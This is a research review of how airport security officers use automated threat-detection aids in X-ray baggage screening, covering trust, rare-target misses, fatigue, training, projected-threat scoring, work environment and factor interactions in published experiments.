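The correlation of 0.56 means that differences in trust accounted for about 31% of the differences in compliance among students. The other three correlations accounted for practically nothing. The groups were so small that the officers' and students' correlations for compliance do not differ significantly, so these results don't establish that trust guides beginners but not experts. The true correlation for students could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 0.8.

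Trust would plausibly predict whether officers switch on an aid better than it predicts how they judge a particular alarm. An officer deciding whether to switch on an aid has only a general opinion of it to go on, but an officer judging an alarm can see the object in the frame, and its appearance should count for more than that opinion.

Hua's participants were best at resisting the face-matching system's wrong answers when they felt certain about the particular pair of faces. Confidence in their general ability did not make people dismiss advice in the 2019 experiment. The officers were far more confident than the students and also followed the aid more often.

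Questionnaires may also miss part of what people feel about an aid. In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied implicit attitudes, which are automatic likes and dislikes that people may not be aware of. They concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and suggested that changing these attitudes might help align trust with an aid's real ability.

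People may disregard advice from any source, not only from machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. If people neglect advice whatever its source, choosing officers who like technology will not solve the problem.

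### Rare threats

One limit that skilled and unskilled officers share is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that seldom appear. Vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2005 that people in a laboratory search missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. His group later found that people searching X-ray images of baggage missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

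Training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained US officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags, with threats common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Officers were better at detecting threats in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. This suggests that a short session with many simulated threats could prepare officers for their shift. But officers had also had the most practice by the fifth set, which may explain part of the gain.

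According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven other remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

Frequently finding harmless prohibited items, such as water bottles, doesn't keep officers from missing bombs. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes experiments in which people searched for two targets, one much more common than the other, and tended to miss the rarer one.

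Detection gets even worse for extremely rare items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner. Players' detection rose with the logarithm of how often an item appeared, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. The players were not officers and risked nothing by missing an item, so the curve cannot predict how often officers would miss a bomb at a checkpoint. But it suggests that results from experiments with a threat in every tenth bag are too optimistic.

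### Does rarity reduce sensitivity or shift the criterion?

If threats are rare, officers could become worse at telling them from harmless items or less ready to report them. The remedies differ, because better images or more training might help officers tell the two apart, but their readiness to report a threat depends on what they expect to find.

Most of the evidence suggests that officers miss more targets when targets are rare because their criterion for reporting one shifts. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the false alarm rate falls along with the hit rate as targets become rarer. A loss of sensitivity would normally reduce hits without reducing false alarms.

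*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment that Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger published in 2020. They gave 71 professional officers a one-hour test twice, once with a threat in every second bag and once with a threat in every eighth. When threats were rarer, officers had lower hit and false alarm rates but a higher d′, which would mean that they were better at detecting threats. Buser considers this implausible, particularly since they also worked faster.

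She attributes the higher d′ to the measure itself and uses dₐ instead. The slope (s in the formula for dₐ) is the change in z(hit rate) per unit change in z(false alarm rate) when only the criterion moves. The two prevalence levels gave a slope of 0.65, but d′ assumes a slope of 1.

With that slope, if an officer becomes more reluctant to report threats, their hit rate might fall from 90% to 83% and their false alarm rate from 12% to 4.7%. Their d′ would rise from about 2.46 to 2.63, while dₐ would stay the same.

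This argument is partly circular. Calculating the slope from the two prevalence levels assumes that prevalence did not change sensitivity, so the experiment cannot also prove that assumption. Earlier studies of X-ray search found slopes close to 0.6, which makes the result more credible, but some of those studies also relied on varying prevalence.

The measured criterion can also shift either because people stop searching early or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting a threat. Both habits lead them to find fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms, so the two rates alone don't show which one caused the shift. Early stopping is a possible cause when targets are rare, because Donnelly and colleagues report that people then look at fewer objects in each image.

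Telling officers how common threats are does not stop them from adjusting to how often threats appear. In Buser's experiment, officers knew how many bags would contain a threat, but they still gradually changed how readily they reported one. They became more ready to report threats in the test with many threats and less ready in the test with few, then stayed stable after the first 20 minutes. They seem to have learned how common threats were from the images rather than from the instructions.

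The experiments by Wolfe and Buser tested people searching without an aid, so any conclusion about aided work is an inference. A frame around a suspicious object should help officers find threats they would miss by stopping their search too soon, because it draws attention to the object. It will help less when officers miss threats because they require stronger evidence before reporting one, since most frames at a real checkpoint surround something harmless.

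An aid could even worsen the prevalence effect on images without a frame. In the earlier example with threats in 3% of bags, about one in four bags with a frame contained a threat, compared with about one in 120 without. If officers adjust separately to each kind of image, they will search those without a frame less carefully than they would without an aid. No study has shown that officers adjust this way. In the closest experiment with an aid, Boskemper and colleagues varied how many bags contained a knife and found that people made poor use of the aid throughout.

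### Time at the screen

European rules allow officers to inspect images for 20 minutes at a time, after which they must do something else for at least ten minutes (CASRA, 2018). The limit in the United States was 30 minutes as of 2015, but Speed and colleagues (2015) could not establish where it came from. Both limits may derive from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals. In the first such study, published in 1948, people watched a clock-like hand for occasional irregular jumps and began to miss more of them after 10 to 15 minutes.

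An X-ray image stays on the screen until the officer makes a decision or the time limit expires, whereas a signal in a vigilance experiment typically lasts less than a second or two, so a moment's distraction is enough to miss it. Officers also stay active, because they have to judge every bag.

Experiments with officers have found a different kind of decline. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) analysed the performance of certified officers who inspected 1,000 images or worked for four hours. Between the first and fourth hours, their hit rate and false alarm rate both fell while their sensitivity stayed the same, and they stopped searching sooner. Rare threats produce much the same pattern.

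Buser's experiment found no decline in detection performance over an hour of screening. One group of officers took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked straight through. The test started a new block of images every five minutes and counted only the first 24 in each block, so that fast and slow officers were scored on the same images. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because officers needed time to warm up. Breaks made no difference to detection, but officers who had none reported more distress.

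A laboratory test lasts an hour or two, but officers do this work every day. For *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues therefore followed officers at an international airport for four months. They let 22 officers inspect images in a remote room for up to 60 minutes, while a comparison group of 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups detected almost the same share of the threats shown by threat image projection, 85.5% and 85.7%.

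Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when officers were processing many images per minute. In Buser and colleagues' model, detection at a high workload dropped by about three percentage points between the average point in a session and one standard deviation later. At an average workload, the estimated drop was about one point, which could be chance. Officers also decided faster and sent fewer bags to search as a session went on, whatever the workload.

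The results fit Rubinstein's 2020 theory that officers save effort by working faster and reporting fewer threats. If they were running out of attention, they should have become slower and raised more false alarms, and if boredom were the cause, detection should have fallen most when there were few images to inspect.

Officers in the field study could stop when they felt tired, so the data from late in a session came disproportionately from those who still felt able to continue. The findings therefore don't show that every officer can screen safely for an hour. Sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, and officers said about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest that time limits of 30 to 40 minutes could work if other airports get similar results.

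Neither of Buser's studies describes a detection aid, so applying them to aided work is again an inference. If officers save effort late in a session, an aid makes that easy, because they can trust it when it marks nothing and concentrate on the areas it frames. Buser and colleagues cite two studies in which people relied more on automation when their workload was high, which makes this plausible.

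The two-hour study by Speed and colleagues included an aid that drew boxes around suspect items on some of the images. Officers had to clear the boxes before judging the rest of the bag. The study did not vary the boxes experimentally, so it cannot show whether an aid speeds up or slows down any decline. Testing this would require half of the officers to work through the same images without boxes.

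### Should airports select officers for these traits?

Officers differ enough for selection to be worth considering. In the field study, stable differences between officers accounted for about 10% of the variation in whether an officer detected a projected threat. Time on task, workload, time of day and how far the study had progressed together accounted for less than 2%. Buser and colleagues conclude that an airport might achieve more by attending to these differences between officers than by controlling workload.

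Selecting officers for their attitude to machines is hard to justify. The link between officers' stated trust and their behaviour is weak or uncertain, and the right amount of trust depends on the aid. An officer who tends to follow machines will do well with an accurate aid but badly with a poor one, and airports update their software much more often than they replace their staff. Candidates who want the job would also have a strong incentive to say they trust the aid.

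It makes more sense to select for the ability to search X-ray images. Buser and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tests of visual ability, vigilance and working memory predicted how well people searched. *Visual search at the airport* (Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues, 2012) found that US officers were more accurate in simple laboratory searches and took this as a sign of greater diligence. But the job may have made them more diligent, and only testing applicants before they start work could show whether they were already that way.

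*Predicting airport screening officers visual search competency with a rapid assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2017), presented at a conference, describes a short test meant to predict how well officers search. Mitroff and Sharpe own part of a company that predicts and assesses performance in aviation security, so the test needs independent evaluation before airports use it to reject candidates.

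Officers' results on the job also need careful interpretation, because the hit rate on projected threats does not show how many bags an officer sends to search needlessly. Buser recommends counting about 100 projected threats per officer for even a rough comparison, and more if the result has consequences for the officer.

An airport should select candidates by how well they perform with an aid rather than by how much they gain from it, because those who gain most are often the ones who search worst without it. The students in the 2019 experiment gained more than the officers but still detected far fewer weapons. A useful test would have candidates use an aid on images that include false alarms, misplaced frames and threats that the aid has missed.

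## How do the organisation and the workplace change the use of an aid?

An officer who can recognise a bomb may still clear the bag because passengers are waiting, or miss a knife because the procedure only requires checking the laptop that the aid has framed. Managers influence how officers respond to alarms through instructions, training, feedback, and pressure from queues and penalties. A few experiments on instructions and time pressure have included an aid. Most of the evidence on training, feedback and remote working concerns how well officers find threats without an aid, so applying it to alarms is an inference.

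### Instructions

Procedures determine whether an officer may clear a framed object on sight and whether the officer must then search the rest of the image. *Aviation Security*, the summary of a thesis on screening at US airports, distinguishes execution failures, in which the officer carries out a sound plan badly, from planning failures, in which the officer follows a plan that doesn't suit the situation. If an officer misses a knife because the procedure covers only the framed object, that is a planning failure, and retraining the officer will not prevent similar misses.

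CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* recommends telling officers to inspect the whole image after every alarm, but the warning that Huegli and colleagues gave their officers did not stop misplaced frames from reducing knife detection. Every officer received that warning, so nobody knows how much it helped. A rule that officers must follow at every alarm might work better, but an airport would have to try it on a randomly chosen half of its officers to find out.

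In the experiments that varied what people were told about an aid, the information did not make them better at telling threats from harmless items. But most participants were students who read a short text, so the results are weak evidence of how instructions that supervisors repeat and enforce would affect screeners.

The thesis argues more broadly that US officers follow rigid procedures by rote and should have more discretion, because autonomy motivates people to perform well. It recommends a pilot study of a new way of working. But in experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, airport officers and the aid together detected fewer threats when the officers could cancel alarms than when every bag that set off an alarm was searched. The case for letting officers search a bag that the aid has passed is therefore stronger than the case for letting them cancel an alarm.

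### Training

Officers need to know what threats and harmless objects look like in an X-ray image to tell a correct alarm from a false one. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, a 2008 conference paper, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues tested whether officers with more training detect more threats. They gave 200 officers at five European sites a test of 2,048 images, which showed each of 1,024 bags once with a gun, knife, bomb or other threat and once without. All five sites used the same computer-based training system, but the officers had spent different amounts of time on it.

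The correlation between the logarithm of training hours and d′ was 0.63, so differences in training accounted for about 40% of the variation in d′. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of hours went with about the same gain, so going from 20 to 40 hours would add about as much as going from 10 to 20.

Training helped most with bombs and with objects seen from an unusual angle. Officers tend to dismiss correct alarms on explosives, but an officer who has learned to recognise the parts of a bomb should accept more of the correct alarms on complete bombs. The benefit may be smaller for bare explosives, which are harder to recognise and were not a separate category in the study.

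The study did not involve an aid, and its results are observational because nobody assigned officers at random to more or less training. Officers with more hours of training may also have had longer careers or more interest in the job, and some sites may have both selected better candidates and trained them more. The study is still good evidence that training and detection are correlated, but the true effect of an extra hour could be smaller than the correlation suggests.

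Commercial interests are another reason to want controlled trials. Schwaninger chairs CASRA, which sells training software. In an interview about a project at Egyptian airports, published in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 32* (2024), a German police liaison officer says that local officers reported significant improvements after a few sessions. This is a satisfied customer's account of the officers' impressions, and it includes no test scores.

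Outside aviation, training can depend much more on the employer. Officers of Australia's agriculture department inspect baggage and mail for plants and animals that could carry disease. A manager there told CASRA that new officers received a short course in recognising images but that later training varied by location. The department began a three-month pilot of new training images in September 2025 but had no results when the manager was interviewed.

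### Feedback from projected threats

Officers almost never learn that they have missed a real threat. Threat image projection, which inserts images of threats into the bag images, gives officers some of this feedback and makes threats appear more often. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from an airport that inserted threats into 2.9% of bag images. An officer screening 200 bags an hour would see about six projected threats in that time. People report targets more readily when they meet them more often, so projection should make officers less inclined to clear a suspicious bag. The records cannot confirm this because they include no officers who worked without projection.

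When officers have an aid, what they learn from projection depends on whether the aid marks the projected threats. If it responds to them as it would to real ones, about one alarm in four will be correct in the earlier example with threats in 3% of bags. But if the projection system adds the threat after the aid has analysed the image, the aid cannot respond to it, and officers would learn that alarms are practically always wrong and that threats turn up in bags the aid has passed. They would then have good reason to search unmarked images carefully, but also to dismiss alarms. The airport's machines had no automated explosives detection, so the records do not show how projection affects the use of an aid.

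Feedback can also reassure officers too much. Buser and colleagues cite a warning from Schwaninger that officers who see threats only when the system projects them may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected no threat. Frequent covert tests can counter this assumption, because a suspicious object that the system did not project may still be a test item. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it in a controlled comparison.

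### Scores, rewards and penalties

Projection also gives each officer a score, which is the share of projected threats the officer detects. At many airports, European rules require officers who fall below a minimum score to take extra training and pass a test before they return to the screen. Some airports also reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

A score needs enough projected threats behind it to be fair. Researchers call the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers, rather than chance, the reliability of the score. If a certain number of projected threats gives a reliability of r, then k times as many should give

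kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This formula closely matched the airport's records. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, so twice as many would give about 0.82. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the officer.

That standard became harder to meet as officers' scores rose and grew more alike. Meeting it took 159 projected threats in the first half-year and 324 in the eighth, and by then 82% of the officers had seen fewer than 324. An airport that penalised its lowest scorers at that point would have risked punishing officers for bad luck. The rise in scores may reflect better detection, but officers may also have come to recognise the stored images.

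Penalties based on these scores could change how officers respond to alarms. The score counts only hits, so an officer can protect it by sending more bags to the search table. If the aid marks projected threats, accepting more alarms also protects the score. Waiting passengers create the opposite pressure, to clear bags. This argument is based only on the incentives. The airport's records do not compare officers who faced penalties with officers who did not.

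### How realistic are the projected threats?

Projected threats can only stand in for real ones if they look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, first interviewed nine officers about how to tell that an image is projected. They then asked 51 other officers from a European airport to rate 600 images from its single-view machines, with at least 12 ratings per image.

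The officers described two kinds of problem. An artifact is a fault in how the system places the threat in the image, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. An unrealistic scenario is a threat placed where no attacker would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

| Share of projected images with the problem | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat on loose items in a tray |
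|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Either or both | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Unrealistic images are generally easier to detect, so they probably inflate the officers' scores. The airport's average score was 88%. If officers had, hypothetically, detected 98% of the unrealistic images, they would have detected only about 83% of the realistic ones. Inflated scores can still show which officers are better if everyone sees a similar mix of images, but they are a poor estimate of how many real threats an airport would catch.

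Artifacts could also teach officers to spot badly placed objects, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider projection useful because about two-thirds of the images looked realistic. However, the officers could only report faults they noticed, and few officers have seen enough real bombs to know exactly how one should look.

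The most obvious improvement is to insert more of the threats into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues would still put some on loose items, because officers might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. Another solution is to show a complete, pre-recorded image of a bag with a threat in it, which staff can check for faults beforehand. This only works where officers cannot see the real bags, because they could otherwise notice that the image doesn't match. Pre-recorded images also allow the airport to include harmless bags and measure officers' false alarms. If the airport ran these images through the aid first, it could measure separately how officers respond to the aid's correct alarms, its false alarms and the threats it misses.

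### Queues, noise and remote rooms

When an airport networks its X-ray machines and sends the images to a separate room, officers can work out of sight of the bags. According to Kuhn (2017), in *Centralised image processing*, airports do this mainly to increase efficiency and capacity. An officer no longer has to wait for bags from one particular machine, so the airport can use its staff more flexibly.

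A remote room also removes the officer from the noise and the queue. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) compared remote rooms with checkpoints at a European airport where the same officers worked in both. Their final analysis covered 1,482 officers and 642,035 projected threats over two years. They also measured average noise levels of 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room at an international European airport.

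Officers missed about 13.1% of the projected threats at the checkpoint. The researchers estimate that the miss rate was 1.14 percentage points lower in the remote room, which means 8.7% fewer misses. Officers in the remote room detected threats slightly faster but took about 0.6 seconds longer before wrongly clearing a bag that contained one. If harmless bags also took 0.6 seconds longer, a lane handling 200 bags an hour would need about two extra minutes of inspection time each hour.

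The response times help explain the difference. If officers had traded speed for accuracy, they should have taken longer to detect threats too. Latscha and colleagues suggest instead that officers in the remote room were readier to report a threat. People who are readier to say "threat" usually give that answer faster and take longer to say "no threat". At the checkpoint, an officer can see that a needless search delays people, but a missed threat has no visible consequence. Removing the queue makes a needless search seem less serious.

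The records contained no false alarm rates, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. The quiet room may also have helped officers tell threats from harmless items. Comparing the same officers in both settings rules out lasting differences between people, but shifts were not assigned at random, and the settings may have differed in other ways, such as lighting. The study is strong observational evidence that the setting matters, but only weak evidence about which feature is responsible.

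Experiments and field observations suggest that noise, queues and time pressure can affect how people search. Latscha and colleagues cite a simulated baggage task in which background speech slowed people down without significantly changing their hit rate. Intermittent noise reduced performance in another search task. Officers in a field study inspected bags faster when queues were long, and time pressure reduced performance in a simulated baggage task. None of these studies measured how an interruption from a passenger or colleague affects an officer who is judging an alarm.

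Time pressure could affect marked and unmarked bags differently. An officer in a hurry has reason to clear an unmarked bag quickly because people are waiting and the aid has found nothing. The queue is also a reason to clear a marked bag, but an officer with little time to look may rely more on the aid, which has flagged the bag. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, time pressure increased people's reliance on the system. However, accepting the system's answer in that experiment did not hold up a line of passengers, so the result does not show what a hurried baggage officer would do.

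Pooling images could create a different kind of pressure if managers use it to give each officer more bags per minute. In the records from both settings, officers missed slightly more threats when they had more images to inspect. But the gain from working remotely was about five times as large as the loss from a one-standard-deviation increase in workload, so a moderate increase would leave most of the gain intact.

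### Breaks and staffing

The European limit of 20 minutes at the screen affects staffing as well as rest, because a lane always needs someone ready to take over. Officers do not have to rest during their ten minutes or more away from the screen, and usually rotate through other positions, such as searching bags and helping passengers unpack their belongings.

Rotation may also affect what officers think of the aid. An officer who moves from the screen to the search table opens many bags that triggered an alarm and finds almost all of them harmless. A colleague who stays in a remote room may hear less about these false alarms. No study has tested this, but an airport could compare how the two groups respond to the same alarms.

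CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 29* (2023) considers the longer sessions suggested by the four-month field study feasible if officers can stop when their concentration fades. This may be difficult at a busy checkpoint. An officer in a quiet room can hand over to a colleague, but one with a queue in front of the lane may feel obliged to continue. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. When officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it stayed stable when they inspected fewer. An airport could therefore allow longer sessions at quiet times and keep the present limit when officers have to work fast.

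The length and timing of breaks seem to matter less for detection. In an experiment by Chavaillaz and others, novices inspected images for an hour and performed equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they wanted. Breaks are still worth keeping because professional officers reported distress when they worked without them, particularly since an hour-long laboratory experiment cannot show the effects of months of distress.

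### Covert tests and the label "human error"

Covert tests are closer to real threats than projection is because they use physical items. They can also reveal failures in the manual search of bags and people. According to *Aviation Security*, several US bodies reported that human error was the main cause of failure in covert tests. These bodies include the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, and the TSA's own test team.

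The thesis summary cites three Government Accountability Office publications for this claim, two from 2000 and one from 2007. The two from 2000 predate the TSA. They are weak evidence about officers who use today's detection software.

The thesis also criticises the label "human error". It argues that the label should prompt an investigation into procedures, technology and the organisation, and that official assessments have lacked this analysis. It attributes some of the agency's problems to low motivation, a lack of trust in management and a human factors team of only nine people. These could plausibly affect performance, but the summary doesn't include any measurement linking them to a missed item.

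Suppose a covert test fails because an officer clears a bag on which the aid has correctly alarmed. The officer may have lacked the training to recognise the item, hurried because of the queue, or followed a procedure that made the alarm too easy to clear. Thousands of false alarms, a partly technical cause, may also have led the officer to stop taking the aid seriously. If the test report lists only "human error", readers cannot tell which of these four causes was involved. An officer who checks the area marked by a body scanner may miss an item for any of the same reasons.

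At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, officers found the test item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests. Officers who scored higher on projected threats did better, and an officer whose score was one standard deviation above average would find roughly 85% of the items. This suggests that projection measures a skill officers also use on real objects.

Detection also varied by checkpoint. After the researchers adjusted for the officer's projection score, machine type, item type and test difficulty, the odds of detection at one checkpoint were almost four times those at the comparison checkpoint. Detection did not differ significantly between the two types of machine. The gap between checkpoints could come from supervision, staffing or queues, but also from the kinds of bags passengers bring.

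When officers use an aid, investigators would also need to know whether it had alarmed on the test item and whether the alarm marked the right place. If it had not alarmed, the equipment failed first, even though the officer might still have found the item. If it had, comparing similar alarms at busy and quiet times would help show whether the queue contributed to the failure. Without these details, an airport cannot tell from a published failure rate whether to retrain its officers, rewrite its procedures or replace its software.

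## When does one factor change the effect of another?

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A queue, for example, might do little harm when images are easy but cause many misses when bags are cluttered. Suppose an airport measures officers' hit rates with and without an aid, on easy and on hard images, and gets these invented results:

| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
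| Without the aid | 80% | 40% |
| With the aid | 90% | 70% |

The aid adds 10 percentage points on easy images and 30 on hard ones. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 20 points.

An airport that tested one factor at a time would miss that the aid helps more on hard images than on easy ones. It might test the aid on easy images and find that the hit rate rises from 80% to 90%, then compare easy and hard images without the aid and find that the rate is 40 points lower on hard images. Adding both effects to the starting rate of 80% would predict a hit rate of 50% on hard images with the aid, but the true rate is 70%.

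Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose an aid cuts misses from 60 to 30 per 100 threats in hard images, and from 20 to 10 per 100 in easy ones. It halves the misses on both kinds of image, so there is no interaction on a proportional scale. In percentage points there is one, because the miss rate falls by 30 points on hard images and only 10 on easy ones. An airport cares about how many threats get through, so percentage points are usually the more useful scale.

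To test for an interaction between two factors, researchers have to measure all four combinations and compare the two gains directly. A gain that is significant in one group but not in the other only suggests an interaction, because the two gains may still be similar in size.

### Devices in trays and devices in bags

Leaving laptops and other electronics in the bag speeds up the checkpoint but makes the X-ray image harder to judge. Huegli and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explosives detection system helps less when the images are harder.

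The study tested 100 officers from one airport and analysed the results of 98, because two had accidentally received the same participant number. It randomly assigned the officers to three groups. One group judged devices in trays without an aid, another used the aid to judge devices in trays, and the third used the aid to judge devices left in bags.

Only 12 of the aid's 46 alarms were correct, and it missed four of the 16 bombs. The researchers told officers the aid's hit rate (75%) and false alarm rate (9%) and had them practise on 56 images with feedback.

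| Share of images reported as a threat | Devices in trays, with aid | Devices in bags, with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs the aid marked | 58% | 46% |
| Bombs the aid missed | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless images the aid marked | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless images the aid did not mark | 9% | 3% |

The first two rows are C and D in the formula for on-screen alarm resolution, AC + (1 − A)D, where A is the aid's hit rate. For trays, the officer and aid together detected about 54% of the bombs (0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40). For bags, they detected about 39% (0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18). The aid alone would have detected 75% in both cases.

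Officers in the bag group were also more reluctant to report anything. The table implies that they reported about 3.5% of harmless images, compared with about 9% in the tray group. Their d′ was therefore no lower than the tray group's (about 1.5 versus 1.4), and their dₐ was only slightly lower (about 1.0 versus 1.1). These estimates are rough, partly because the two groups saw different mixes of harmless trays and bags. But they suggest that much of the fall in detection came from a stricter criterion, since an officer who sees only clutter has no visible reason to stop the bag.

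The result was different for guns and knives, which the aid never marked. Officers did not detect them less often when the devices were in bags. Huegli and colleagues found that this interaction between type of threat and group was highly significant.

### Did officers rely on the aid too much?

Officers in the bag group missed 82% of the unmarked bombs, compared with 60% in the tray group. Huegli and colleagues conclude that officers over-relied on the aid when the images were hard. However, a missed bomb is evidence of over-reliance only if the officer would have found it without the aid.

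For trays, the group without an aid provides a comparison. The paper plots this group's hit rate for bombs but doesn't state the number. The rate was significantly lower than the aided group's, so it must have been below about 54%, which means that officers without the aid missed more than 46% of the bombs. If the unmarked bombs were no harder to find than the others, over-reliance can explain at most 14 of the 60 percentage points, and none of them if unaided officers found 40% of the bombs or fewer.

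The false alarms are evidence against over-reliance in the tray group. If officers with the aid had been leaving unmarked images to it, they should have reported fewer of the harmless ones than unaided officers did. They reported more. Unaided officers must have reported about 5% of the harmless images, since the aid nearly doubled the false alarm rate, while officers with the aid reported 9% of the harmless images it had not marked.

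The trust questionnaire gives little support either. Among the 59 officers who completed it, those who trusted the aid more were not significantly more likely to clear unmarked bombs (a correlation of 0.20).

A direct test would compare the two tray groups on the four unmarked bombs alone. Both groups appear to have judged the same trays, so the researchers may already have the data.

This comparison can't be made for bags because nobody judged them without the aid. The best substitute is an earlier experiment that used no detection aid. In *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013) randomly divided 80 certified officers into four groups. Officers saw laptops either inside or outside the bags, in either one fixed view or five views from slightly different angles that they could play as a short sequence.

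Officers detected threats much less well when the laptops stayed in the bags, and detection of explosives was among the worst affected. The paper omits the detection scores for security reasons, so they can't supply the data missing from the later experiment. But the drop in detection makes it likely that unaided officers would also have missed many of the bombs in bags. The 82% could come from over-reliance, difficult images or both, and difficulty probably accounts for much of it.

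### Did the aid help less with the harder images?

Huegli and colleagues also conclude that the aid improved bomb detection only when devices were in trays. They could not test this interaction because one of the four combinations was missing. Instead, they compared officers who had hard images and an aid with officers who had easy images and no aid. In the invented example at the start, the same comparison would be 70% against 80%, which would make a very useful aid look harmful.

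The aid may have helped more with the bags than with the trays. Officers with the aid found 40% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 18% of those in bags. If officers without it would have found all bombs at those rates, the aid raised detection by about 14 percentage points in trays and 21 points in bags. This assumption could be wrong, because there were only four unmarked bombs and the aid may have made officers search less carefully. If unaided officers would have found 39% of the bombs in bags, the aid did not improve detection there.

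Compliance could have been lower for bags simply because officers recognised fewer bombs for themselves, without any stronger cry-wolf effect. On the same assumption, officers without the frame would have missed 60 of every 100 marked bombs in trays, and the frame led them to report 18 of those, or 30%. In bags, they would have missed 82, and the frame led them to report 28, or 34%. An alarm was therefore about equally likely to change an officer's mind in both groups.

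The case for automated decision holds whichever explanation is right. If every alarmed item went to the search table and officers treated unmarked images as before, detection would rise to 85% for trays and about 80% for bags. Leaving devices in bags would then lower detection by about 5 percentage points instead of about 15. The share of harmless images sent to the search table would also rise, from about 9% to 18% in the tray group and from about 3.5% to 13% in the bag group.

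Huegli and colleagues recommend having passengers leave their devices in the bag, combined with a search of every bag that sets off an alarm. They expected scanners using computed tomography to bring the false alarm rate below 5%, which would make the extra searches easier to manage.

### More views of the same bag

Mendes and colleagues used all four groups needed to test whether extra views help more when laptops stay in the bag. They found no interaction (p = 0.55). The five views improved detection slightly whether laptops were left in or taken out, but did not make up for leaving them in.

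Guns may be an exception. Officers with five views and laptops left in bags did worse than officers with one view and laptops removed on every other kind of threat, but the two groups did not differ significantly in detecting guns. This evidence is only suggestive, because the direct test of whether the benefit of extra views depended on both the laptop's placement and the type of threat was not significant (p = 0.32).

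The extra views may have slowed officers more when laptops were inside. They added about 4 minutes per officer to the whole test when laptops were outside and about 12 minutes when they were inside, even though the test with laptops inside had only two-thirds as many images. The researchers did not compare these two increases directly. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference, so it could be due to chance.

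### Time pressure, advice and expected locations

Officers may struggle because images are hard or because time is short. Riegelnig and Schwaninger (2006), in *The Influence of Age and Gender on Detection Performance*, suggested that a queue might make officers more willing to clear a bag. They expected this pressure to affect officers' criterion but not their sensitivity, which they thought depended largely on training.

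*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes an experiment in which time pressure affected both how people searched and how well they performed. The researchers analysed data from 45 people with no screening experience, who looked for guns and knives in greyscale images. Participants had five or ten seconds per image and worked with an aid in one half of the session. They saw each full image for a fifth of a second, then had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. This let the researchers measure how much of each bag people had searched.

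The aid was right on 85% of images. It showed a red or green signal before each image appeared and then a frame of the same colour around the image, so it did not show where a weapon was. The aid's sensitivity (dₐ) was 2.59. Participants averaged 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, so only the five-second group did worse than the aid.

The researchers did not find that the advice helped the hurried group more (p = 0.18 for the interaction on dₐ), although that group should have had more to gain from it. Overall, the aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3% to 86.3%.

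Time pressure raised the criterion, making people more reluctant to report a weapon, while the aid lowered it, probably because most of the aid's errors were false alarms. There was no sign that either factor changed the other's effect (interaction p = 0.58).

Some earlier studies found that extreme time pressure made people follow an aid more closely, and Hua and colleagues found the same with face matching. The luggage experiment may have applied too little pressure to have this effect. Its participants also had little reason to follow the aid more often, because copying every verdict would have given 85% accuracy and the hurried group already reached 83.7%. With only 45 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest interaction.

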